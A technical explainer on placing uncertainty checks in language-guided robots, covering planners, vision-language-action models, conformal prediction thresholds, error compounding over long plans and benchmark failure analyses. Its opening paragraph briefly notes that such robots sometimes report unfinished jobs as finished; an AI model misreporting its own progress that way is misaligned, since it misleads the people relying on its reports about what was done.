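# Where to place uncertainty checks when language model plans become robot actions

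## The layers between an instruction and a movement

A language-guided robot takes its task in ordinary words, such as "put the bowl in the microwave", and computes the movements itself. Since about 2022, many of these robots have combined a language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts camera images, with a second learned network that steers the arm. Such systems can now tidy kitchens that were not in their training data, but they also drop cups, pick up the wrong object and report unfinished jobs as finished. One defence is an uncertainty check, which estimates how likely the system is to be wrong at a given moment and makes the robot stop, ask or replan when the estimate gets too high. Engineers can put a check at several points between the instruction and the motors, and its position determines which mistakes it can catch.

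The instruction goes first to a planner, the language or vision-language model that turns it into a sequence of steps. The planner receives the text and one or more camera images, and it outputs a step as a short phrase, such as "pick up the bowl". A sensible plan for this request has four steps: open the microwave, pick up the bowl, put it inside, and close the door. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested a robot on nearly the same task with a plastic food container and gave one point for each of these four steps. A planner runs rarely, in many systems only at the hand-off, when one step counts as finished and the next begins.

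Each step then goes to the action model, the learned network that turns the step and camera images into movements. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, meaning an action model built on a vision-language model. It receives two or three camera images, the text of the step and the current joint angles, and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements produced all at once. Each chunk holds 50 actions and takes 73 milliseconds to compute on a consumer graphics card. A robot that accepts 50 commands a second carries out 25 of them in half a second, and then the model computes a new chunk from new images.

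At the bottom sits the motor controller, conventional software that drives the joints to the commanded positions. In a later Physical Intelligence model, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe, the targets arrive at 50 Hz and simple proportional-derivative controllers track them. The torque on a joint follows a rule of the form

$$\text{torque} = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q,$$

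where $q$ is the measured joint angle, $\dot q$ its speed, and the two constants set stiffness and damping. This loop commonly runs several hundred to a thousand times a second. Nothing in it refers to bowls. If the bowl catches on the door frame while the target keeps moving, the gap between target and measured angle grows, and the motor pushes harder until it reaches a limit. The π0.5 robots had no collision detection or trajectory planning between the model and these controllers.

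### How different systems divide the work

In the designs of 2022 and 2023, the planner chose from a fixed library of skills, each a controller for one short task. Google's SayCan (2022) is the best-known example. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the source of the bowl request, describes a system called KnowNo with a similar split. A language model proposed possible next steps, and a separate low-level module converted the chosen one into motion. Other systems of the period had the language model write short programs. Choosing from a fixed list suits uncertainty checks rather well because each option comes with a probability, but it also limits the robot to what is on the list.

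A VLA model loosens that limit because it accepts a step in free text, and many current systems put a planner on top of one. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Orchestra. A general language model breaks the instruction into ordered steps. Two vision models locate and track the relevant objects, and an adapted π0.5 proposes an action chunk. A separate small network uses recent images to classify progress on the current step into one of eleven categories. When it outputs the last category, the software discards the waiting chunk and moves to the next step. The planning layer helps with long instructions. Given a single instruction covering 6 to 18 steps, plain π0.5 completed 0.93 consecutive steps on average, while the same action model under Orchestra completed 3.60.

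π0.5 can also do both jobs alone. It first writes the step as text and then generates the chunk from that text, which Black and colleagues express as a product of two distributions:

$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell).$$

Here $\ell$ is the user's request, $\hat\ell$ the step the model writes, $o$ the images and joint state, and $a$ the chunk. The first factor does not contain $\ell$, so once the model has written "pick up the metal bowl", the part that generates movements has no access to the original request and cannot correct the choice. A check could therefore go between plan and movement even in a single network. The model's successor, *π*0.6* (2025), keeps this arrangement. It also predicts steps less often than it generates actions, which it outputs as joint angles and gripper commands at 50 Hz.

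The newest arrangement has no robot-specific model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm the following week. Soon after, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported tests in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, each model practised for five episodes and then faced ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

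Results varied widely around the average from task to task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. The task closest to the bowl and microwave example was putting a dish in a dishwasher, and the models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes. No model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

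A language model said to have "direct control" of a robot usually gives commands at a level above the joints. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra output a sequence of waypoints, each a position and orientation for the gripper, while ordinary motion-planning software moved the arm between them. The model succeeded in 92.1% of 800 simulated episodes. In the *Embo-Harness* (2026) experiments, which used a different benchmark, the same model succeeded 20.0% of the time when it commanded joint positions and 40.0% when it wrote eight-frame action chunks. In tests by Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, models also mostly failed when they controlled joints themselves and did better when they supervised a pretrained controller.

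Whether a frontier model still needs an action model underneath it is an open question, and the two best comparisons disagree. On the memory benchmark that Jedlicki and colleagues used, a system pairing GPT-6 Astra with a trained VLA model reached 79.1%, below the 92.1% for waypoints alone, though the two systems differ in several other ways. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, made a cleaner comparison over 510 simulated household, retail and factory episodes. GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 46.7% of them, doing best on short tasks (73.2%) and worst where parts had to fit together precisely (11.3%). Overall success rose to 53.0% when it could use π0.5 as a tool, and to 56.0% with InternW0-Δ, a model that predicts future video along with actions. Both results may well be right, since remembering which cup hides a cube is a different problem from threading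 a nut.

Speed is the more practical reason to keep the layers apart. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) cites the latency of frontier models as the reason for leaving motor execution to a fast local model. Even a small local planner can be too slow. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, measured one that took longer to write a plan than the robot took to carry it out, so the arms stood still for 71% of the running time. They then changed the planner to write a whole waypoint in each pass through the network.

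| System | Computing time per call | Robot time between new observations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra giving every waypoint (Jedlicki and colleagues) | 18.3 s on average | simulator pauses during the call |
| GPT-6 Astra giving every waypoint (Yao and colleagues) | not measured here | 1.6 s (median) |
| Planner over an action expert (Xie and colleagues) | 1.09 s, cut to 0.125 s | up to 1.07 s |
| π0.5 on the EBench tasks (Yao and colleagues) | not measured here | 1.0 s |
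| InternW0-Δ on the EBench tasks (Yao and colleagues) | not measured here | 0.33 s |
| π0 (Black and colleagues) | 0.073 s | 0.5 s or 0.8 s, depending on the robot |

These intervals limit what a check can do. There is time at a hand-off for a score that needs a second call to a frontier model, but not within a half-second chunk. An episode in the first row took 9.5 calls on average, or almost three minutes of computing. A real kitchen would have kept changing during that time.

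### How an action model produces a movement

Action chunks go back to ACT, a 2023 imitation-learning method. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in a household-robot contest, credits ACT with making motion smoother over time and allowing a sequence to run without new observations. π0's developers tried blending overlapping chunks, found that this hurt performance, and went back to executing each chunk without new observations. New camera images do not affect the commands during the half second a chunk lasts.

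Two families of method generate the chunk, and they leave very different material for an uncertainty check.

The older family of models writes actions as text. Designers divide the range of each coordinate, such as the height of the gripper, into bins and give every bin a token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. The model, OpenVLA for example, outputs one token at a time and computes a probability over all the bins for each. A probability of 0.9 on one height bin means the distribution is sharp, while 0.2 on each of five widely separated bins suggests that the prediction is uncertain. Obtaining these probabilities takes no extra computation, but generating an action is slow because every token needs its own pass through the network. The slow planner that Xie and colleagues studied wrote its waypoints the same way and needed 56 passes for seven waypoints of eight values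 each, plus one pass to read the input.

Diffusion and flow matching avoid the token-by-token loop. A diffusion policy learns to remove noise from movements: training adds random noise to human demonstrations, the network learns to predict the noise, and at run time it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in stages. Flow matching, which Black and colleagues class as a variant of diffusion, uses a simpler path. *ScaleVLA* (2026) sets it out compactly. Take a demonstrated chunk $A$ and a random chunk $\epsilon$, and mix them in proportion $\tau$, a number between 0 and 1:

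$$A^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A.$$

As $\tau$ rises, the mixture travels in a straight line from noise to the demonstration, with velocity $A - \epsilon$. The network receives the mixture, $\tau$ and the observation, and learns to predict that velocity. To produce a new movement, the software draws random noise and repeatedly applies

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v(A^\tau, \tau, \text{observation}).$$

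π0 uses ten such updates with $\delta = 0.1$, *ScaleVLA* four. For a single coordinate, suppose that the noise is −1.0 and the right value is 0.4. The ideal velocity is 1.4, each of the ten updates adds 0.14, and the coordinate arrives at 0.4. The large vision-language part of the network runs once per chunk and only the small action part repeats, which is why the whole computation fits into 73 milliseconds.

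Flow matching also handles tasks with several good solutions, such as gripping a bowl by its left or right rim. A network trained to output one best movement tends to average the two, so the robot's fingers close in the middle. A flow-matching model instead produces one of the two grips, depending on the noise it started from.

The model outputs one chunk of plain numbers, without a probability or any indication of whether other chunks were nearly as likely. A check on such a model must get its score indirectly, for instance by generating several chunks from different noise and measuring how far they spread, or by reading the network's internal activations. Spread needs careful interpretation, given the two rims. π0.5 is a mixed case. Its training represents actions as tokens and later adds flow matching. At run time it writes the step as text and generates the chunk by flow matching, so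 token probabilities are available only for the planning half.

### What a check measures

An uncertainty check consists of a score, a threshold and a response. For the bowl, the score might be the planner's probability for its preferred step, the threshold 0.8, and the response a question to the user. A check on the action model might use the spread of ten sampled chunks as its score and halt the arm when the spread passes a threshold. The response matters as much as the score because the robot can be uncertain for different reasons.

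Ambiguity is uncertainty about what the user wants. For example, a user might ask for the bowl when a plastic one and a metal one are both on the counter. The robot can resolve this by asking the user which one they mean, but not through more training.

Incapability means that the action model cannot carry out the step, whatever the user meant, for example because the microwave is on a shelf beyond the arm's reach. Jedlicki and colleagues recorded a similar failure in which the arm itself was the limit. In four episodes, GPT-6 Astra lifted the correct container and then told the arm to put it down out of reach. The arm stopped 6 to 7 cm short, the underlying software reported no error, and the motion did not end until the episode timed out. Asking the user which container to lift would not have helped, because the robot needed a different place to put it down.

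Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of relevant training data rather than from randomness in the world. If every bowl in the training data was rigid, the action model may or may not succeed with a folding silicone bowl. More demonstrations would reduce this uncertainty, but a wet bowl could still slip by chance. Unfamiliar conditions can lower success rates. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, Qwen-RobotManip, a VLA model trained on 6,600 demonstrations of the test tasks, succeeded in 55.4% of episodes with unseen backgrounds and in 33.8% when objects, backgrounds and wording all changed together. The useful response to this kind of uncertainty is to stop or call for a human operator, since the user's intention is clear.

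### Setting the threshold

A confidence threshold of 0.8 makes sense only if the planner is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the steps to which a calibrated planner assigns 0.8, about 80% are correct. Language models are often poorly calibrated. If a planner is right in only 70 of every 100 cases in which it reports 0.9, an engineer who sets the threshold at 0.9 and expects ten errors per hundred will get thirty.

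Conformal prediction works around the problem by using held-out examples to set the threshold, so that the set of kept options contains the right one at a chosen rate. The planner's probabilities need not be calibrated. Ren and colleagues give the recipe in its basic form. Engineers first collect $N$ situations for which they know the correct step. For each, they compute one minus the probability that the planner gave to that correct step, so a high score means that the planner did badly. They sort the scores and take the one at rank

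$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 examples and a permitted error of 15%, this is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the threshold is the 341st smallest score.

The formula adds 1 to count the new situation. If that situation is drawn from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands at or below the 341st smallest score is at least 341/401, or 85.04%. Using rank 340 would give 84.79%, just short of 85%.

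Suppose the 341st score is 0.88 (the numbers from here on are invented). The robot then keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12.

| Candidate step | Planner's probability | In the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.58 | yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.27 | yes |
| Put the plastic bowl on top of the microwave | 0.10 | no |
| Put the plate in the microwave | 0.05 | no |

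Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl. If the probabilities had been 0.91, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, only one option would have remained and the robot would have acted without asking. A stricter error limit of 5% moves the threshold to the 381st score, so at least as many options remain and the robot usually asks more questions.

The guarantee covers only new situations drawn from the same source as the examples, and a different kitchen or a user with different habits may break that condition. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With sets of 400, the true rate varies from set to set around 85%, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 percentage points, and Ren and colleagues tighten the error setting to allow for this. Most importantly, the guarantee covers whether the right step is in the set, not whether the arm can then lift the bowl. The same method does work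 with other scores, however, including scores from the action model.

### Where a check can sit

In the order in which the bowl request passes them, the places are these:

1. At the plan, before anything moves, where the planner's probabilities can reveal that two bowls fit the request.
2. Between planner and action model, where software can estimate whether this robot can carry out this step in this scene.
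3. Inside the action model while it computes a chunk, where internal activations may differ between familiar and unfamiliar situations.
4. At the finished chunk, where token probabilities or the spread of several samples serve as a score.
5. Between the chunk and the plan, where a comparison can show that the arm is about to move towards the wrong bowl.
6. At the motor controller, where limits on position, speed and force apply whatever the layers above have output.
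7. At the hand-off, where new camera images show whether the bowl is in the microwave before the robot closes the door.

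## How errors pass from plan to movement and build up

Each step in a plan gives the robot another chance to fail. If every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, regardless of what came before, and the first failure ends the attempt, the robot completes a plan of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, it would complete the four-step microwave job 81% of the time and an 18-step job 40% of the time.

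The same assumptions also give the distance the robot gets on average. It completes at least $k$ steps with probability $p^k$, and adding these up gives the expected number of consecutive successes:

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^n = \frac{p\,(1-p^n)}{1-p}.$$

For a long plan, $p^n$ is nearly zero and the sum approaches $p/(1-p)$, which is 5.7 steps at a success rate of 85% and 19 steps at 95%. Cutting the failure rate to a third more than triples the expected number of steps completed before the first failure, so a small gain in the success rate of single steps can have a large effect on the plan.

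### A test on plans of 6 to 18 steps

RMBench-Compose, the benchmark Wen and colleagues built to test Orchestra, provides measurements to compare with this arithmetic. It chains short skills, such as pressing a button or uncovering a block, into instructions of 6, 10, 12, 14 or 18 steps, one length for each of five simulated environments. Each step begins in the scene the previous one left. The robot has 150 to 300 actions per step, depending on the environment, and the episode ends if it runs out. Apart from one retrained variant, the action models learned only from single-step instructions and short demonstrations. Every system ran 100 episodes per environment.

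In the table, the formula column applies each system's success rate on isolated steps to the five plan lengths and averages the results.

| System | Success on isolated steps | Consecutive steps by the formula | Consecutive steps measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, whole instruction at once | 85.0% | 4.7 | 0.93 |
| HarnessVLA with the same π0.5 | 85.0% | 4.7 | 2.99 |
| Orchestra with the same π0.5 | 85.0% | 4.7 | 3.60 |
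| Orchestra with its adapted π0.5 | 95.2% | 8.6 | 7.35 |

Most of the drop from 4.7 to 0.93 has causes other than accumulated chance failures. The model was trained on single steps, so an 18-step instruction was unfamiliar text, and it had no record of which steps it had already done. Either problem could explain the result. Wen and colleagues partly separated the two by retraining the adapted model on full instructions with matching demonstrations, while keeping its extra inputs. The retrained model averaged 1.50 steps. Unfamiliar wording therefore explains fairly little of the drop, and the main difficulty seems to be tracking which steps are done.

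Orchestra both splits the instruction into steps and decides when to move on, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes to the gain with the unchanged action model. HarnessVLA, which reached 2.99, also gives the action model one job at a time, but it adds fixed, hand-programmed motions and can retry a failed contact. The two systems manage the same action model in rather different ways and get a similar gain, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from naming the current step.

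Conditioning the action model raised the average from 3.60 to 7.35 steps. The adapted π0.5 receives the locations of the relevant objects and six recent images from each camera. It succeeds more often on isolated steps, and from that improvement alone the formula predicts a rise from 4.7 to 8.6, a factor of 1.8 compared with the measured 2.0. Most of the gain therefore comes from more reliable individual steps. Recent images mattered more than locations, since the average fell to 3.76 without the images and to 6.01 without the locations. The size of the difference varied by task. When the robot placed blocks on mats, the average fell from 13.06 steps to 4.19 without recent images but only to 11.95 without locations. When it had to swap blocks, removing the locations lowered the average of 9.97 steps by 2.7.

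Plan length was a poor guide to difficulty. The full system completed an average of 13.06 of 18 steps when placing blocks, but only 2.11 of 10 when picking up objects. Replacing the planner, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Qwen3.7-Plus barely changed the overall average, which went from 7.35 to 7.19. But the instructions already listed the steps in order, so little planning was needed. A request like "tidy the kitchen" would have been a much harder test of the planner.

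Some tasks also depend on the planning layer for memory. On nine tasks from the original RMBench, Orchestra succeeded in 68.2% of episodes, compared with 42.0% for Mem-0, the best earlier system. Nearly three quarters of that lead came from two tasks, one that requires the robot to remember an object that is now out of sight and one that requires it to press buttons a set number of times. On the button task, Orchestra succeeded in 97% of episodes and Mem-0 in none.

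### What crosses a hand-off

Orchestra's progress evaluator, the small network that triggers each hand-off, learns from the timing of demonstrations when a step is over. Software divides each demonstrated step into eleven equal stretches of time and labels every frame with its stretch. If a step lasts 110 frames, the last ten get the final label.

At run time, the evaluator and the action model work in parallel. Until the evaluator picks the last category, the robot carries out 30 of the 50 actions in each chunk before both models run again. At the hand-off, the software also clears the image history, and the vision models locate the next step's objects in the current scene.

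A single image is often not enough to tell whether a step is over. If a cover lies in front of an exposed block, the robot may have just uncovered the block or may be about to cover it again. Using six frames instead of one raised the evaluator's on-time switches from 77.0% to 96.6% of 500 test cases and cut early switches from 12.8% to 2.6%. A simpler classifier that had only the labels "done" and "not done" switched early in 1.2% of cases, but 43.4% ended in a false switch at the time limit.

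The remaining 3.4% of mistimed switches seem to have done little harm, even over a long plan. When Wen and colleagues replaced the evaluator with the simulator's exact signal of completion, the average rose only from 7.350 to 7.374. If each mistimed switch had ended the episode, the formula's prediction for the full system would have dropped from 8.6 steps to 7.0. Most of these switches were apparently harmless, or fell on steps that the robot would have failed anyway.

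The hand-off rule ignores some information that an uncertainty check could use. The evaluator outputs a probability for each category, but the software uses only the largest, so it triggers the hand-off whether the last category is barely ahead or nearly certain. The labels also mark time within successful demonstrations, so the last category means that the scene resembles the end of a demonstration, which may not mean the step worked. Other progress monitors assess the result more directly.

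Even when the hand-off is correct, a step can fail because the previous one left the scene in an awkward state. Suppose that in step three the robot puts the bowl in the microwave with its rim sticking out by two centimetres. A loose check counts the bowl as inside, so the robot moves on to step four and fails to close the door. The log records the failure at step four, although step three caused it.

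The benchmark gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The unadapted π0.5 succeeded on 85.0% of isolated steps but on 76.0% of the steps it attempted within Orchestra's sequences. The adapted model fell by a similar amount, from 95.2% to 86.7%. On the block-swapping task, the unadapted model fell from 98% to about 86%. At 98%, the formula predicts 12.1 consecutive steps out of 14, but the robot managed slightly more than six. Wrong object locations and bad hand-offs could explain part of the loss, but exact hand-offs barely helped the full system, so inherited scenes seem the likelier cause. Multiplying success rates measured on freshly reset scenes will therefore overestimate how well the robot performs a full sequence.

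### Errors within a step

Errors can also build up within a single step of the plan. If the model computes a new chunk of actions every half second, a ten-second step takes 20 chunks, and each one changes the images the model uses to compute the next. A small error can move the arm to a position that no demonstration covered, where the next chunk is likely to be worse.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting error can grow with the square of the number of decisions. Suppose a task has $T$ decisions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the model departs from the human demonstrator at decision $t$, in a situation taken from the demonstrations, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these rates.

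- Until its first mistake, the model has acted exactly as the demonstrator would, so it is still in familiar situations. The probability that the first mistake comes at decision $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
- After that mistake the robot may be somewhere the training data never covered. In the worst case every decision from $t$ onwards goes wrong, which costs at most $T-t+1$.

Multiplying and adding up gives

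$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon .$$

With 20 decisions and a constant error rate of 1%, the first sum is 2.1 wrong decisions. If mistakes did not spread, the expected number would be 0.2.

The quadratic bound is a worst case, but some problems do reach it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites such examples and gives a much milder bound for tasks that allow recovery. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to $T$. If the bowl slips onto a towel, $u$ is the cost of the few decisions needed to regrasp it, but if the bowl shatters, $u$ can be as large as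 the cost of the rest of the task. Checks are therefore most useful just before actions whose errors can't be undone.

The milder bound holds only if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the model itself reaches. To lower that rate, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger. In each round, the model controls the robot, the demonstrator supplies the correct action for each situation the robot reaches, and the model is retrained on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the training data include situations that result from the model's own mistakes.

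#### When actions are numbers

Both bounds count an action as right or wrong. This works for a planner choosing among four options, but a learned model almost never reproduces a continuous motor command exactly, so almost all its actions count as wrong and the bounds give no useful guarantee.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of deviations instead and found a more severe worst case. They constructed control problems in which the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and any disturbance dies out by itself. Even so, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes a larger error in execution than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Adding a fixed kind of random noise to the imitator does not help.

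The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and demonstrator, and the demonstrations are too few to tell which world the robot is in. The feedback that stabilises one world destabilises the other. An imitator could be safe in both by doing nothing, but then it would fail to copy the demonstrator. If it does try to copy the demonstrator, small errors grow exponentially in at least one of the worlds. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands led to less error in the end than any of the learned controllers, even though it started out worse.

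This result shows only that some problems are hard, and a task like loading a dishwasher may not be one of them. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the intended path avoid exponential error growth. Less simple imitators, such as those that output chunks of actions or sample from a diffusion model, may avoid it too. In the same simulation, a diffusion policy did better than plain imitation, and executing four or eight actions per chunk improved it further. If the dynamics are themselves unstable, however, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only from fixed demonstrations.

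Why should executing actions without looking help? Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give an explanation based on stability. Take two runs of the same robot with states $x$ and $x'$ and commands $u$ and $u'$. The system is stable in their sense if, for some constant $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

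$$\|x_t-x'_t\| \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k-u'_k\| .$$

Every past difference is multiplied by a factor $\rho$ at each time step. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $C = 1$, a difference in the starting state shrinks to 35% of its original size after ten steps. A learned model that reacts to each new observation can prevent this by overreacting to small deviations. While a chunk runs, the model cannot react, so the deviation has time to shrink. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the total error is at most a constant times the error on demonstrations, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action does not have this benefit.

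The guarantee depends on the robot being stable without the model's feedback. Zhang and colleagues argue that motor controllers provide this stability because they pull the arm towards each commanded position. For systems without it, they recommend adding small random noise to the demonstrator's commands as they go to the robot during data collection, while recording the original commands, so that the data show how to recover. Some demonstrations should be collected without added noise.

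In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether a small error in a robot arm's command grows or shrinks over the following time steps, using twelve simulated manipulation tasks. From thousands of points in these tasks, Goyal replayed the recorded actions with an error added to the first one, about as large as the model's typical error, and fitted an exponential rate to the resulting deviation. In most states the rate was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than decay. On three tasks from one benchmark, the median rates were 0.009, 0.015 and 0.017 per time step, which over 24 steps enlarge an error by about 24%, 43% and 50%. Much of the growth comes early, so measuring over only a few steps overestimates the rate.

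These results need not contradict the theorem, which holds for systems that meet its condition. A motor controller can return the hand to its commanded position, but it does not put back a bowl the hand has nudged. The results do suggest that chunking also works for other reasons. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports one from the human demonstrations. Over 90 simulated tasks, the human's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten time steps earlier, perhaps because people respond with a delay. A model that computed a single new action at every time step, always from an old observation, matched chunking on these tasks. Old observations also contain less of the model's own recent error. Lazzati and colleagues also found that a chunked model behaves like an ensemble, because it learns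 to predict the same action from observations of many ages.

In Goyal's second experiment, which matters more for uncertainty checks, the model computed a new action from fresh observations at every time step after the error. This replanning rarely made a clearly growing error clearly shrink. A check that responds to a high uncertainty score by running the same action model again sooner may therefore achieve little. The response has to bring in something new, such as a different step from the planner, help from a person, or a retreat to a familiar position.

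### Which layer the failures come from

On current robots, most recorded failures begin in the movement rather than the plan, so a good check on the plan alone is not enough.

Wen and colleagues also ran Orchestra on a two-armed robot, using four tasks of three to five steps each, such as preparing breakfast and sorting objects into a bin. The adapted action model completed an average of 2.75 consecutive steps, and the unadapted one completed 2.20. They then sorted 65 failures of the full system by cause, including some from attempts they had restarted and left out of the success rates.

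| Cause | Share of 65 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action execution | 87.7% | The hand knocks an apple away while trying to grasp it |
| Progress estimation | 6.1% | The bread is in place, but the evaluator does not register it in time |
| Object localisation | 4.6% | The vision model points to the wrong object instead of the snack bag |
| Task decomposition | 1.5% | The plan lists one snack bag twice and omits a box |

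The last row is a single case, but it is the most instructive one for deciding where to place checks. The robot could do each step in that plan. Even if the action model had carried out every step correctly, the box would still have been on the table at the end. A check on movements cannot detect this error, because it lies in what the plan leaves out.

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, found a less clear pattern with a cheap open-source arm that has loose joints and imprecise motors. They trained three VLA models and ACT on 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, then ran each model 20 times per task, for 320 attempts in all. Their "execution" figure is the average of two shares, the share of failed attempts with an unstable grasp and the share with pointless repetition. Their "semantic" figure is the share of failed attempts in which the robot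 acted as if the scene were in a different state, for example by making the transport movement after failing to pick up the object.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Execution failures | Semantic failures | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56.25% | 91% | 46% | 8 of 26 |
| Wall-X | 51.25% | 100% | 62% | 8 of 39 |
| ACT | 33.75% | 93% | 98% | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 94% | 70% | 1 of 31 |

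The two failure columns add up to far more than 100%. Yu and Qiu describe a scheme with one main cause per failed attempt, but their counts overlap heavily. For example, all five of ACT's failures at moving a pen have three labels each. The figures therefore show how often each symptom appeared, not what share of the failures it caused. The label "semantic" also fits poorly when the robot moves as if carrying an object that is not in its gripper. The robot interpreted the instruction correctly but did not detect that its grasp had failed, which a camera check after the grasp might have caught.

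Such shares change with the task, even for one model on one arm. When π0.5 packed snacks into a box, all nine of its failures included a false belief about the scene. When it sorted blocks by colour, only 5 of its 18 failures did, while all 18 involved an unstable grasp. The Orchestra tasks had clear instructions and few steps, so a modern language model had few chances to plan badly. If users said "put that away" in a crowded kitchen, the share of planning failures would probably rise, even with the same robot.

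The way researchers count failures also affects which errors they see. In Orchestra's real-world tests, any failed step ended the attempt, so a dropped fork at step one could hide a mistake in the plan for step four. As action models improve, attempts will last longer and researchers will see more of these hidden mistakes. Vision-language models can be used to diagnose failures, but they sometimes get the cause wrong, as LITEN's did.

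The shares also don't measure severity, so a knocked-over apple counts the same as a wallet thrown in the rubbish. A robot can often try again after a poor grasp, but a wrong plan carried out well can do damage without any visible sign of trouble. To decide where to put a check, an engineer would have to weight each failure by the harm it does and the chance that the check catches it, and neither study reports those numbers.

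### How far an error spreads

Success rates also hide whether a robot recovers from its mistakes. In the SO-101 tests, π0.5 recovered from 6 of 12 failures while packing snacks and from none of 8 while sorting colours. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, propose two measures that follow an error over time. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the agent makes a mistake at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The error propagation rate at a lag of $k$ is

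$$\text{EPR}_k = \Pr(e_{t+k}=1 \mid e_t=1) - \Pr(e_{t+k}=1 \mid e_t=0).$$

A value of 0.4 at lag 3 means that a mistake now raises the probability of a mistake three steps later by 40 percentage points. The second measure, the propagation attenuation coefficient (PAC), describes how quickly the risk fades. It is the slope, with its sign reversed, of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of $\Pr(e_{t+k}=1 \mid e_t=1)$ against $k$, so higher values mean faster recovery.

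ReCAPA, a system built by Zeng and colleagues, tries to keep each action consistent with the current subgoal and each subgoal consistent with the whole task. During training, a network learns to predict a summary of the higher level from the lower one, and a mismatch produces a correction. On simulated household tasks, ReCAPA's error propagation rate at lag 10 was 0.082, compared with about 0.3 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4. On another household simulator, ReCAPA and an earlier system, LLaMAR, recovered about equally fast in 20-step tasks, with coefficients of 3.1 and 3.2. In 140-step tasks, ReCAPA's coefficient was 2.0 and LLaMAR's was 1.0.

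The propagation rate measures correlation, so it can be positive even when no error has caused another. For example, suppose half of all episodes are hard, with a 40% chance of an error at every step, and half are easy, with a 10% chance. Even if errors never influence each other, an error makes it more likely that the episode is a hard one. The probability of a later error is therefore 34% after an error and 22% after a correct step, which gives a rate of 0.12. ReCAPA's rate of 0.082 is lower than that. The differences between the systems are large enough to be interesting, but some of them may reflect how many episodes each system found hard.

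The attenuation coefficients are best read as a ranking, because taken literally, with the lag in single steps, a coefficient of 3.1 would mean that the risk of another mistake falls 22-fold at every step. All of these agents choose from discrete actions in simulation, such as "grab" or "walk", so the results apply to the upper layers and don't cover the slips and drifts of a real arm.

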